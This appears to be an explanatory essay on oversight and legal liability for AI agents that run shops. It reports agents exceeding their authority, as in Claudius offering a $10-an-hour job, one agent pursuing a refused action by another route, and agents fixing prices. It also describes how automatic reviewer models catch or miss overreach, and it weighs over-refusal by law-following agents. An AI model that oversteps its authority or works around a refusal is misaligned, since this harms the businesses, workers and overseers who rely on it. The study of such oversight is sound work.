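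A short list of the senior agent's duties reduced the rate of following the vague majority from 48% to 28%, but it also lowered agreement with the majority when the majority was right, from 99% to 91%. Xie and colleagues did not compare supervisors that shared a model with their juniors with ones that did not, so their results can't show how much of Cash's trouble came from sharing a model with Claudius.

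### Procedures and checklists

Anthropic got more out of procedures, such as the price and delivery checks it gave Claudius, than out of Claudius's boss, Cash. It concluded that "bureaucracy matters", because checklists help an organisation remember its past mistakes. It also thought the merchandise agent, Clothius, was more successful than Cash, partly because Clothius had a separate job, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drink.

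The questions on a checklist are narrower than the ones a supervisor asks. Cash could approve a deal because it sounded innovative, but the question "What is the most we could lose?" has to be answered with a number. A checklist for job offers could include where the person will work, what the minimum wage is there and which manager has agreed to the hire. Claudius could have answered the first two questions by searching the web, and having to name a manager would have stopped it from making the offer.

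The software has to show the agent the checklist at the right moment, because the agent may forget it, as Luna forgot its own lateness policy. *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (News Anyway, 2026) reports that in July 2026 an employee warned Luna of a half-hour delay and then opened the shop 91 minutes late, and Luna recorded "no issue".

### Where the approval step belongs

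Approval has to come before the agent sends the offer. Take the job offer, and suppose that the employee had said yes:

1. Claudius offers $10 an hour.
2. The employee accepts, perhaps within a minute.
3. She works a shift.
4. The shop pays her at the end of the week.

A person who approves payments first hears about the job at step 4, when refusing to pay would only add a wage dispute to the problem.

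The software therefore needs to hold the first message that states a wage, or any other term the agent can't agree to alone. Claudius could still have asked which items were missing and said that it would ask a manager about security.

An agent that needs approval for every message can't really negotiate. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes agents that ask a person to approve a whole plan instead of each step. A shop manager could similarly approve hiring one guard for up to eight hours a week, for a month, at $20 to $24 an hour. The agent could then bargain within those limits, but would have to refer an applicant's request for $26 to the manager.

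An agent that asks for approval only at the end decides too much on its own. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents that shopped on websites. OpenAI's Operator asked for confirmation before it placed an order, but people were frustrated that it had already chosen among several acceptable products without consulting them.

The business also has to decide what happens if the manager doesn't answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that the agent pause, so that silence never counts as consent. A refusal needs to apply to the deal itself, however the agent rewords it. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) had refused several of an agent's requests, but the agent carried on by another route. If a manager rejects Claudius's proposal to hire a colleague as a guard at $10 an hour, Claudius shouldn't then offer that colleague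 $10 of store credit for each hour spent by the fridge.

### What the approver needs to see

An approver who saw only "Price lock contract with a customer, $260" would have had little reason to object to the onion deal. The request should name the counterparty, give the full terms, state the worst-case loss and say what kind of deal it is in law. For the shop's two plans, it could have looked like this:

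| | Onion contract | Security job |
|---|---|---|
| Counterparty | A product engineer, acting as an individual | A member of the Education team, who already has a job at Anthropic |
| Full terms | In January, pay or receive the difference between $0.65 a pound and the market price of 400 pounds; the shop supplies nothing | $10 an hour; no hours or end date stated |
| Worst-case loss | No limit; $540 at $2 a pound | No limit without an end date; $153.44 for each eight-hour day at San Francisco's minimum wage |
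| Legal category | Payment that depends on a future price; possible swap with an individual | Employment; wage below the local minimum |

The legal category of a commitment also helps the business choose who should approve it, because any manager can see that $10 is less than $19.18, but few would recognise a swap.

There is some evidence that fuller requests improve decisions. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse actions that an agent proposed in email, document and purchasing tasks. Half of the actions broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four displays:

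| What the display showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full history as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

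Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from stating the consequence could be due to chance, and Hossain and colleagues call their analysis exploratory. Even with the best display, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe actions.

Their display took its facts from a record of the agent's actions, not from the agent's own description. A shop should do the same, because Cash described the onion terms as "Brilliant!" *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests a panel with the agent's reasons for the proposed action. Those reasons can be useful, but it would be safer to show them only after the approver has read the terms.

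Approvers can also work hard but check the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised coding agents. They ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden fault. They felt about equally confident whether or not they were good at finding the faults in a task. Similarly, an approver who carefully checked Cash's multiplication would have confirmed that 400 × $0.65 is $260 but missed every problem with the deal.

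### Approval by habit

The largest set of figures on how people respond to agents' requests comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Most of those requests were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people had stopped reading. Anthropic tested this more directly with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a programming session, the software replaced one routine request with a clearly dangerous command. Overall, the testers refused it only 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

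Anthropic ran this study on its own product and used it to justify replacing human approval with an automatic check. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a shop manager would. But other research has found something similar. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to decide on every action approved 40% of the unrequested ones (96 of 238). About a third of them let the agent add $12 of travel insurance, and about a third let it buy a $25 airport lounge pass.

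Some of those people may have wanted the insurance. If a principal knowingly approves a purchase, it is authorised, even if it wasn't her idea. The risk is that she approves it without thinking and is still bound by it.

Another group in Yan's study could set rules in advance for each kind of action, letting the agent take it freely, requiring it to ask first, or forbidding it. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent asked, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions, and overall they blocked fewer of these than the people who decided on every action. So an "ask" rule for a category of commitment may achieve little, and a business should choose "never" for commitments it already knows it would refuse.

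*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising agents for long periods wears down the skills needed to supervise them. It calls for developers to add deliberate friction at important moments, and for businesses to rotate their reviewers and train them to notice fatigue. A shop could also borrow Anthropic's method and occasionally slip in a fake bad deal, such as a job at $10 an hour, to see how many its managers catch.

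Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent proposed, against 3% of individual requests. Many of those rejections were presumably about taste rather than danger, but the difference suggests that people read plans more critically than frequent small requests. A manager who sees two job offers a month is more likely to read them properly than one who also approves every small purchase.

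### A narrower automatic check

In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate model reviews the riskier actions and blocks those that seem dangerous or go beyond what the user asked for. This model blocked 89% of the commands in the study with paid testers. In an earlier test on 52 actions in which a real agent had overstepped, it missed 17%.

The reviewer in that earlier test was a Claude model, Sonnet 4.6, checking other Claude models, so using similar models doesn't make a check worthless. But unlike Cash, which had sales targets to pursue and chatted with Claudius all night, this reviewer has one question to answer. Anthropic also removes the agent's explanations from what the reviewer reads, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. The reviewer is instructed to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. By that standard, an instruction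 to make a profit would not authorise Claudius to hire a guard.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. In one example, it treated a request to "clean up" some work as permission to overwrite the record of earlier changes. A shop's reviewer could make the same mistake with an instruction to "deal with the thefts". Anthropic says that auto mode doesn't replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

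### When a review pays for itself

A business can estimate which deals are worth a person's time. Let p be the chance that a deal is bad, c the share of bad deals that a review catches, L the loss from a bad deal and k the cost of a review. A review pays if

p × c × L > k

As an illustration, suppose that 2% of deals are bad, that a review catches 80% of those, and that it costs $5 of a manager's time. Taking the onion contract's baseline of $260 as the loss, the expected saving is

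0.02 × 0.80 × 260 = $4.16

which is less than $5, so the onion deal would go through without a review.

With the same 2% and $5, a review pays only if the possible loss is above 5 ÷ (0.02 × c). The catch rate makes a big difference to this:

| Share of bad deals caught | Smallest loss worth a review |
|---|---|
| 80% (illustrative) | $312.50 |
| 17% (Anthropic's testers early in a session) | About $1,471 |
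| 5% (the same study, after 50 or more requests) | $5,000 |

Oddly, the rule implies that a shop with tired managers should review fewer deals. That makes sense if the managers can't do any better, but the shop would gain more by sending them fewer requests.

Reviewers also refuse some good deals. With the best display in Hossain and colleagues' study, people refused 14.2% of legitimate actions. If a good deal earns the shop $20, refusals at that rate add about $2.78 to the cost of each review and raise the threshold in the table's top row to about $486.

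The inputs are the main weakness. The shop could lose more than $260, which is only the size of the onion contract. If onions reached $2 a pound, the loss would be $540 and the expected saving $8.64, so a review would save more than it costs. The loss has no limit, so no figure for L is really right. The 2% is also an average over ordinary deals, and a kind of deal that is new to the shop is more likely to be bad. At 10%, the expected saving would be $20.80 even with a loss of $260.

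The rule does even worse with the job offer. A day's work at $10 an hour costs $80, for an expected saving of $1.28. At San Francisco's minimum wage, the day costs $153.44, for an expected saving of $2.46. Under a money threshold, the unlawful wage therefore appears safer than the lawful one, and lower offers are less likely to be checked.

So some kinds of commitment need review whatever the amount. Hiring does, because the problem with an offer may be that the pay is too low. So do payments that depend on a future price, and any other promise with no cap on what the business might owe. A money threshold still works well for ordinary stock, where the most the shop can lose is roughly what it paid.

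### Must a person approve everything that goes out?

Willison's rule that a person should stay in the loop whenever an agent's actions affect outsiders is meant to protect those outsiders rather than the business. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a customer who follows a similar rule. Kai, an engineer, uses automatic approval for all his own programming but checks each item when the work affects other teams.

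Andon Labs, which ran Mona's café, takes nearly the opposite view. The company writes in its profile, *Andon Labs*, that "Safety from humans in the loop is a mirage." In its launch post for Andon Market, quoted by blooloop, it predicted that "humans will not be able to stay in the loop". Lukas Petersson has said the company wants to automate every part of an organisation, according to Observer.

The evidence on habitual approval gives Andon Labs' view some support. If an agent sends 100 messages a day, a person would need about 55 minutes to check them at 33 seconds each, the time Hossain and colleagues' volunteers took with the best display. Checking the messages of ten such agents would take more than nine hours a day, and the reviewer would probably stop paying attention long before the end. Willison's rule is therefore more practical for one café than for a company with a thousand agents.

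But the evidence is mostly about people who face a stream of small requests. It doesn't show that people can't judge a few important ones, and Andon Labs still relies on people to do so. After the dismissal at Andon Market, Petersson said the company would step in if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision. News Anyway also reports that software compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts staff when Luna breaks a rule. An alert can limit the damage from a bad promise if somebody corrects the promise before the counterparty relies on it, but an applicant can accept a job offer in seconds.

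Whether people can keep checking serious commitments depends largely on whether those commitments multiply as fast as messages do. If agents come to hire thousands of people a day, Andon Labs may turn out to be right, and businesses will need automatic checks that are good enough to trust with a job offer. A single shop is far below that volume. Luna hired at most three people in its first few months, and a manager could have read all three offers quickly.

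## Who answers for the agent: liability and legal duties

When an agent makes an unauthorised promise to an outsider, the deployer usually bears the loss, because it put the agent to work and the agent has no money of its own. But the company that supplied the agent can bear part of the loss, as can the outsider if she trusted a promise no reasonable person would have trusted. Suppliers try to settle in advance who bears the loss through their terms of business, and legislators have begun to propose duties specific to AI agents.

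### A week's work at $10 an hour

Suppose a San Francisco shop that is open to the public buys an agent from a software vendor, which built it on another company's language model. The agent has no authority to hire, but it offers an outsider full-time work as a guard at $10 an hour. She already works 10 hours a week at the city's late-2025 minimum wage of $19.18, and she quits that job because the new one would pay $400 a week instead of $191.80. She guards the shop's fridge for 40 hours, and a manager sees her there and lets her continue. The shop pays her $400, but then the owner learns what the agent offered and sends her home. She needs five weeks to find another part-time job.

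Her unpaid wages come to

40 × 19.18 − 400 = $367.20

and the pay she missed from her old job comes to

5 × 191.80 = $959

The shop will almost certainly have to pay the $367.20, since it knowingly let her work and she can't sign away the minimum wage. The $959 is harder to recover. Employment is at will, so the shop could have ended even a properly authorised job after a week. She could argue that the agent misled her about its power to hire, as Air Canada's chatbot misled Jake Moffatt about refunds. She could also cite Toscano v. Greene Music (2004), in which a California appeal court let a man who had resigned for a promised job claim the wages he would have earned had he stayed. Her case differs from his because his new job never started, while hers lasted a week.

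Small changes in the facts could decide who bears the $959:

| Facts | Who probably bears it |
|---|---|
| The agent's profile stated that only a manager could hire, and she had read it | The guard |
| The shop advertised the job and sent applicants to the agent | The shop |
| The shop required approval for job offers, but the vendor's software failed to hold the message | The shop at first, then perhaps the vendor for part of it |
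| An employee switched off the approval step against company policy | The shop |

The shop would struggle to pass the loss on to its own staff. *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Dickinson Wright, notes that employees sometimes deploy agents without the IT or legal department knowing. The shop could discipline such an employee, but California generally makes employers cover the losses that employees incur in doing their jobs.

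The guard could also sue the vendor or the developer. She has no contract with either, so she would need another kind of claim, and courts have only begun to consider such claims. Dickinson Wright describes Mobley v. Workday, in which a federal court in California let a job applicant argue that Workday, the company selling the AI hiring tools and not its software, was the employer's "agent" and therefore liable for discrimination. In Garcia v. Character Technologies (2025), a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company go forward.

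But product liability mainly covers injuries and property damage, and the guard has lost only income. The AI LEAD Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin, would classify AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Hawley's office. The bill would help her only if it covered purely financial losses.

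### Why "the AI did it" is a weak defence

The shop is unlikely to avoid liability by arguing that nobody there offered the guard a job and that the software acted by itself. According to Dickinson Wright, whoever uses a tool is responsible for what it does.

California has gone further with Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used artificial intelligence" that allegedly harmed the plaintiff cannot argue as a defense that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

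In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from her office, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell explains why she wrote the bill, using the example of AI that had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide. That is very different from a job offer, so a court might hesitate to treat a broken promise as a "harm" under the section, although the wording contains no such limit.

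The law removes a defence but does not create a claim, so the guard must still prove that the shop owes her wages or misled her. The shop keeps every other defence, including evidence about causation and foreseeability. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, a defendant may also show that somebody else was partly at fault.

The shop could therefore still argue that the agent had no authority to hire. That argument concerns whether the shop made a promise, and it doesn't depend on the AI having acted autonomously. The shop could also claim that it could not have foreseen the offer. That claim has been harder to make since December 2025, when Anthropic published the story of Claudius and the security job, because a business with a similar public-facing agent can now read about a very similar mistake.

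### How suppliers' terms move the loss

The guard never agreed to the supplier's terms of business, so they can't take away her rights. But they can determine whether the shop gets any of its money back. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest AI developers has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes.

Suppose the shop had told the agent to hold job offers for approval, and the vendor's software failed to hold this one. The software did send an alert, which the shop ignored. A court awards the guard her $959 and puts 70% of the blame on the shop and 30% on the vendor:

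0.70 × 959 = $671.30 for the shop

0.30 × 959 = $287.70 for the vendor

In California, a person with a financial loss can generally collect all of it from any defendant who shares responsibility. The guard demands the whole $959 from the shop, and the shop asks the vendor for $287.70. If the terms make the shop solely responsible, it probably won't get that money and will bear the full $959. If the guard sues the vendor instead, and the terms require the shop to reimburse the vendor for such claims, the shop still pays the $959.

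There is a reasonable case for this arrangement, because the deployer decides what the agent may do, whom it talks to and how closely anyone watches it, and the developer of a general-purpose model can't know whether a particular shop is hiring. But a deployer can't retrain a model that ignores its instructions, and if the terms spare the developer the cost of such failures, it has less reason to fix them. A large customer might negotiate a promise that the approval step will work, with compensation if it doesn't, but a snack shop will probably have to accept the terms as written.

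### Amazon v. Perplexity: permission from the other side

An agent can have its principal's full authority and still lack permission from the business it deals with. Amazon and Perplexity, an AI search company, have been in dispute over this since November 2025. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an Assistant that can use a customer's Amazon account and order goods at her direction. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products to use the store. Perplexity then declined to add a label that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant's traffic.

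In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She found that Amazon would probably win under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and under a similar California law. She did not think the customers' permission mattered, because Amazon had not given its own (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). The injunction never took effect because courts suspended it during Perplexity's appeal (Ballard Spahr, 2026).

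The Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction on 4 August. It held that it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", with the Assistant as her tool. This depended partly on how the Assistant works. It takes screenshots on the user's own computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions for navigating the site but do not communicate directly with Amazon's servers. The court accepted that a more autonomous agent, or one with a more direct connection to a website, might lead to a different result.

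The court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win against Perplexity under two hacking laws. Its ruling did not establish that a customer's permission overrides a shop's ban, and it left Amazon free to bring other claims, such as breach of contract. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, and on 10 September the court refused, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

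Amazon then invoked its conditions of use. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity in September and blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant. People who sent Muse to shop on Amazon saw a notice that its access "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed". On 1 December, Eslinger (2026), in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, reported that a judge had narrowed the amended lawsuit but let Amazon's claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed.

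The rule that a user's permission can't override a website's prohibition is no longer good law as Judge Chesney applied it to Perplexity, but it may well still hold in contract law. If a shop's agent orders crisps from a site that bans AI agents, the order can be within the agent's authority and still break terms the shop accepted when it opened the account. The site could close the account or perhaps sue.

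The same problem could arise if the agent found the guard through a job board that forbids automated recruiting. The board could remove the shop's account, but the shop would still owe her the wages.

In the August ruling, Perplexity avoided the injunction because the court attributed the access to the person using the agent. If a court reasoned the same way about a job offer, it would look first to the shop that deployed the agent rather than the company that built it.

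### Laws and proposals in December 2026

On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill on hacking by AI agents. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, it would make operators liable if they knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage, and developers liable if they had reason to know of an agent's hacking abilities and failed to add reasonable safeguards. The guard could not use it, because the case involved no hacking.

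MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes Hawley's principle that "if you break it, you pay for it". A law that broad might apply to a shop that carelessly let its agent recruit, but Hawley's bill is much narrower. Dickinson Wright was still treating the bill as a proposal on 9 November.

Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act deals more directly with authority. It would let consumers use agents of their choice on platforms with at least 50 million US customers or subscribers, according to *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026). The consumer would have to authorise the agent expressly, and the authority would have to be "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable". Agents would also have to make clear to websites that they had valid authorisation, according to Senator Warner's office (2026).

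FindKnowDo's unofficial summary, *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents*, lists further duties for companies that provide such agents. They would have to act as a prudent person would, keep records that the user can review, and get her specific consent before passing her authority to another agent. They could not contract out of their duties to her, which would rule out some terms that suppliers now impose on businesses.

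The draft would also change the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, because a large platform could block an agent only if the agent was unregistered, repeatedly enabled malicious activity or had lost the user's consent. But CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* reported that Warner released the text in June to collect comments before formally introducing it. The draft protects the person the agent works for, and the guard is on the other side of the deal. The only part likely to help someone in her position is the duty to show valid authorisation, but the draft requires agents to show it to websites and online services, not to job applicants.

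California's September 2026 law concerns firing rather than hiring, and deals with cases where AI alone decides to dismiss someone. The guard's dismissal would not fit that description because the owner sent her home himself. The dismissal at Andon Market would be a harder case, because people at Andon Labs prompted, reviewed and carried out Luna's recommendation. A company shouldn't be able to avoid such a rule by having someone approve every dismissal without reading the file, but Andon Labs did more than that.

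Singapore has chosen to issue guidance rather than impose liability. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The voluntary framework advises businesses to limit an agent's powers before deployment, make particular people accountable for it and decide when a person must approve its actions. A shop that followed it would probably have required approval before the agent offered anyone a job. The guard could not sue the shop merely for ignoring the framework, but a lawyer might use it as evidence of what a careful business does.

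The UK's Competition and Markets Authority says a business is responsible for how its AI agent treats consumers, much as it is for an employee. The regulator can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law. EU consumer law also covers anyone acting on a trader's behalf, and the EU's AI Act requires companies to design systems that talk to people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. That disclosure would have helped the gym worker whom Bengt hired without saying it was an AI, but it would not tell an applicant whether the AI had the authority to hire her.

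Those consumer rules are also of little use to the guard, because she was looking for work, not buying anything. The EU's new product liability rules cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but they compensate for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for lost pay alone.

### Is existing law enough?

Someone who thinks that agency and contract law can handle AI agents could argue like this:

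1. A business already answers for much of what its software promises, and for losses it carelessly causes.
2. A business that has to pay for its agent's mistakes has good reason to limit the agent.
3. Counterparties can protect themselves by asking a person to confirm an unusual deal.
4. Courts can adapt general rules to new technology, whereas a statute about one kind of AI soon becomes outdated.
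5. So legislators do not need to create special duties for AI agents.

Premise 1 is convincing for the guard's wages but less so for the $959. Premise 3 is fair when the promise is strange, like a truck for a dollar, but an applicant who receives an ordinary job offer on a company's own website has little reason to call the manager.

Premise 2 depends on people making claims. Suppose the agent hires ten guards at different shops owned by the same company, and each works one week at $10 an hour. Together they are underpaid by $3,672. If only one of them complains, and her claim costs the company twice her shortfall, the company pays $734.40 and is still $2,937.60 better off than if it had paid all ten properly. Workers can sue as a group, and the state can investigate an employer on their behalf, but somebody has to notice the underpayment first.

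An unlawful deal is even harder to notice when it benefits everyone who knows about it. When agents fix prices, as some did in Andon Labs' simulations, the customers who overpay have no reason to suspect it, and neither member of the cartel will sue the other to enforce the minimum price. Contract law is therefore little help, but competition authorities exist partly to catch such deals.

*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) disputes premise 4, calling it naïve to assume that the legal order will adapt itself to superintelligence and reckless to wait patiently for a solution. But its argument concerns systems far more powerful than a shop agent. The record for ordinary commerce is more encouraging. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act's rules on contracts made by software date from 1999 and still settle much of the guard's case.

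### Agents that refuse unlawful acts

Cullen O'Keefe and his co-authors want to change the agent as well as the liability rules. Their "Law-Following AI" proposal is that developers should design agents to refuse illegal actions, even when those actions would benefit the principal. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) restates and examines this proposal.

Their argument starts from how the law treats human agents. A manager who breaks the law on her employer's orders can be personally liable, so she has a reason to refuse. Agency law assumes, in their words, that "agents maintain an independent obligation to follow the law". An AI agent can't be fined or jailed, so a principal could use one to do things that employees would refuse to do. To prevent this, O'Keefe and his co-authors would design AI agents to refuse illegal orders.

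If a manager told such an agent to hire the guard at $10 an hour, it would refuse and perhaps suggest $19.18. This refusal would protect her better than a right to claim the difference afterwards. But the agent could still offer her $20 an hour without permission, because that wage is lawful, so the proposal addresses only half of what went wrong in the shop.

The most serious difficulty is working out what the law requires. The minimum wage depends on where the guard works, but an agent can look that up. The onion contract is harder, because even the colleague who stopped it probably cited the wrong law. If the agents had learned from that objection, they might have refused a lawful sale of actual onions for delivery in January. They might then have offered the customer the same cash-settled bet on potatoes, which is probably illegal.

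An agent that is usually right about the law would still refuse many lawful deals. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 proposed deals are unlawful. The agent recognises 9 of them and also wrongly objects to 5% of the lawful ones. Its objections are then correct in only

9 ÷ (9 + 0.05 × 990) ≈ 0.15

or about 15% of cases. For each unlawful deal it stops, it turns away five or six lawful ones.

A supporter can reply that the agent could refuse only where the rule is clear and easy to check, as with a wage below the local minimum, and refer doubtful deals like the onion contract to a person. That seems the most practical version of the proposal. The 15% figure would then mean extra work for a manager rather than lost sales. For wages, the false alarms should almost disappear because the agent is comparing two numbers. But this version still relies on the agent recognising that a deal is doubtful,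 which Cash failed to do.

It also matters whose reading of the law an agent follows, because businesses often take legal positions that regulators dispute, and sometimes the businesses win. Perplexity's Assistant kept shopping on Amazon after a judge had found that doing so was probably unlawful, and the Ninth Circuit sided with Perplexity. An agent designed to follow the strictest interpretation would have stopped in March. If a few developers build most agents, their lawyers' cautious readings could in effect become the rule for thousands of businesses that never had a chance to contest them. Limiting mandatory refusals to actions that settled law prohibits would avoid much of this problem.

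Other laws are hard to apply to software. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that many depend on human ideas such as intent. If a law forbids knowingly underpaying someone, it isn't obvious when an agent has broken it. The paper also notes that some actions are harmless when a person does them but harmful when AI systems do them at great speed or scale, so an agent could comply with every existing law and still cause harm. Among other remedies, it suggests amending the law.

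### Disclosure and insurance

Legislators could instead require deployers to disclose what their agents may agree to. This would be a small burden on deployers, and it might have led the guard to keep her part-time job.

However, disclosure can shift the loss onto the person least able to bear it. A shop could write "nothing this agent says is binding" at the bottom of every page, then keep the profit from the agent's favourable promises and disown the rest. The guard would then lose her claim to the $959 because of a notice she probably didn't read. A fairer duty would require the agent to state the limit when it matters, such as when an applicant asks about pay. It would also still hold the business to promises within its published limits.

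Insurance would address another weakness in the existing rules, which is that a deployer may be unable to pay what it owes. Mona's café lost most of its starting capital within three months. If it had closed owing wages, its baristas could have turned to Andon Labs, but workers at an independent shop might have had nobody to turn to. If the law required deployers to carry insurance, the guard could be paid even after the shop had closed. Insurers might also charge less to a shop that required approval for job offers.

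Insurance would be an expensive way to cover small losses. If one shop in a hundred faced a $959 claim each year, the average cost would be $9.59 per shop, and administering the policy would probably cost more than that. Insurance makes more sense for large, rare losses, but the onion contract had no maximum loss, and insurers don't usually sell policies without a cap on what they pay out. Policies for employment disputes also commonly exclude unpaid wages, the part of the guard's loss that the shop is most likely to owe.

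An insurer would also need to know how often agents make promises beyond their authority and how much those promises cost. Until deployers record and share those figures, an insurer would have to guess at the premium, and a careful deployer could pay about as much as one that sets no limits on whom its agent can hire.
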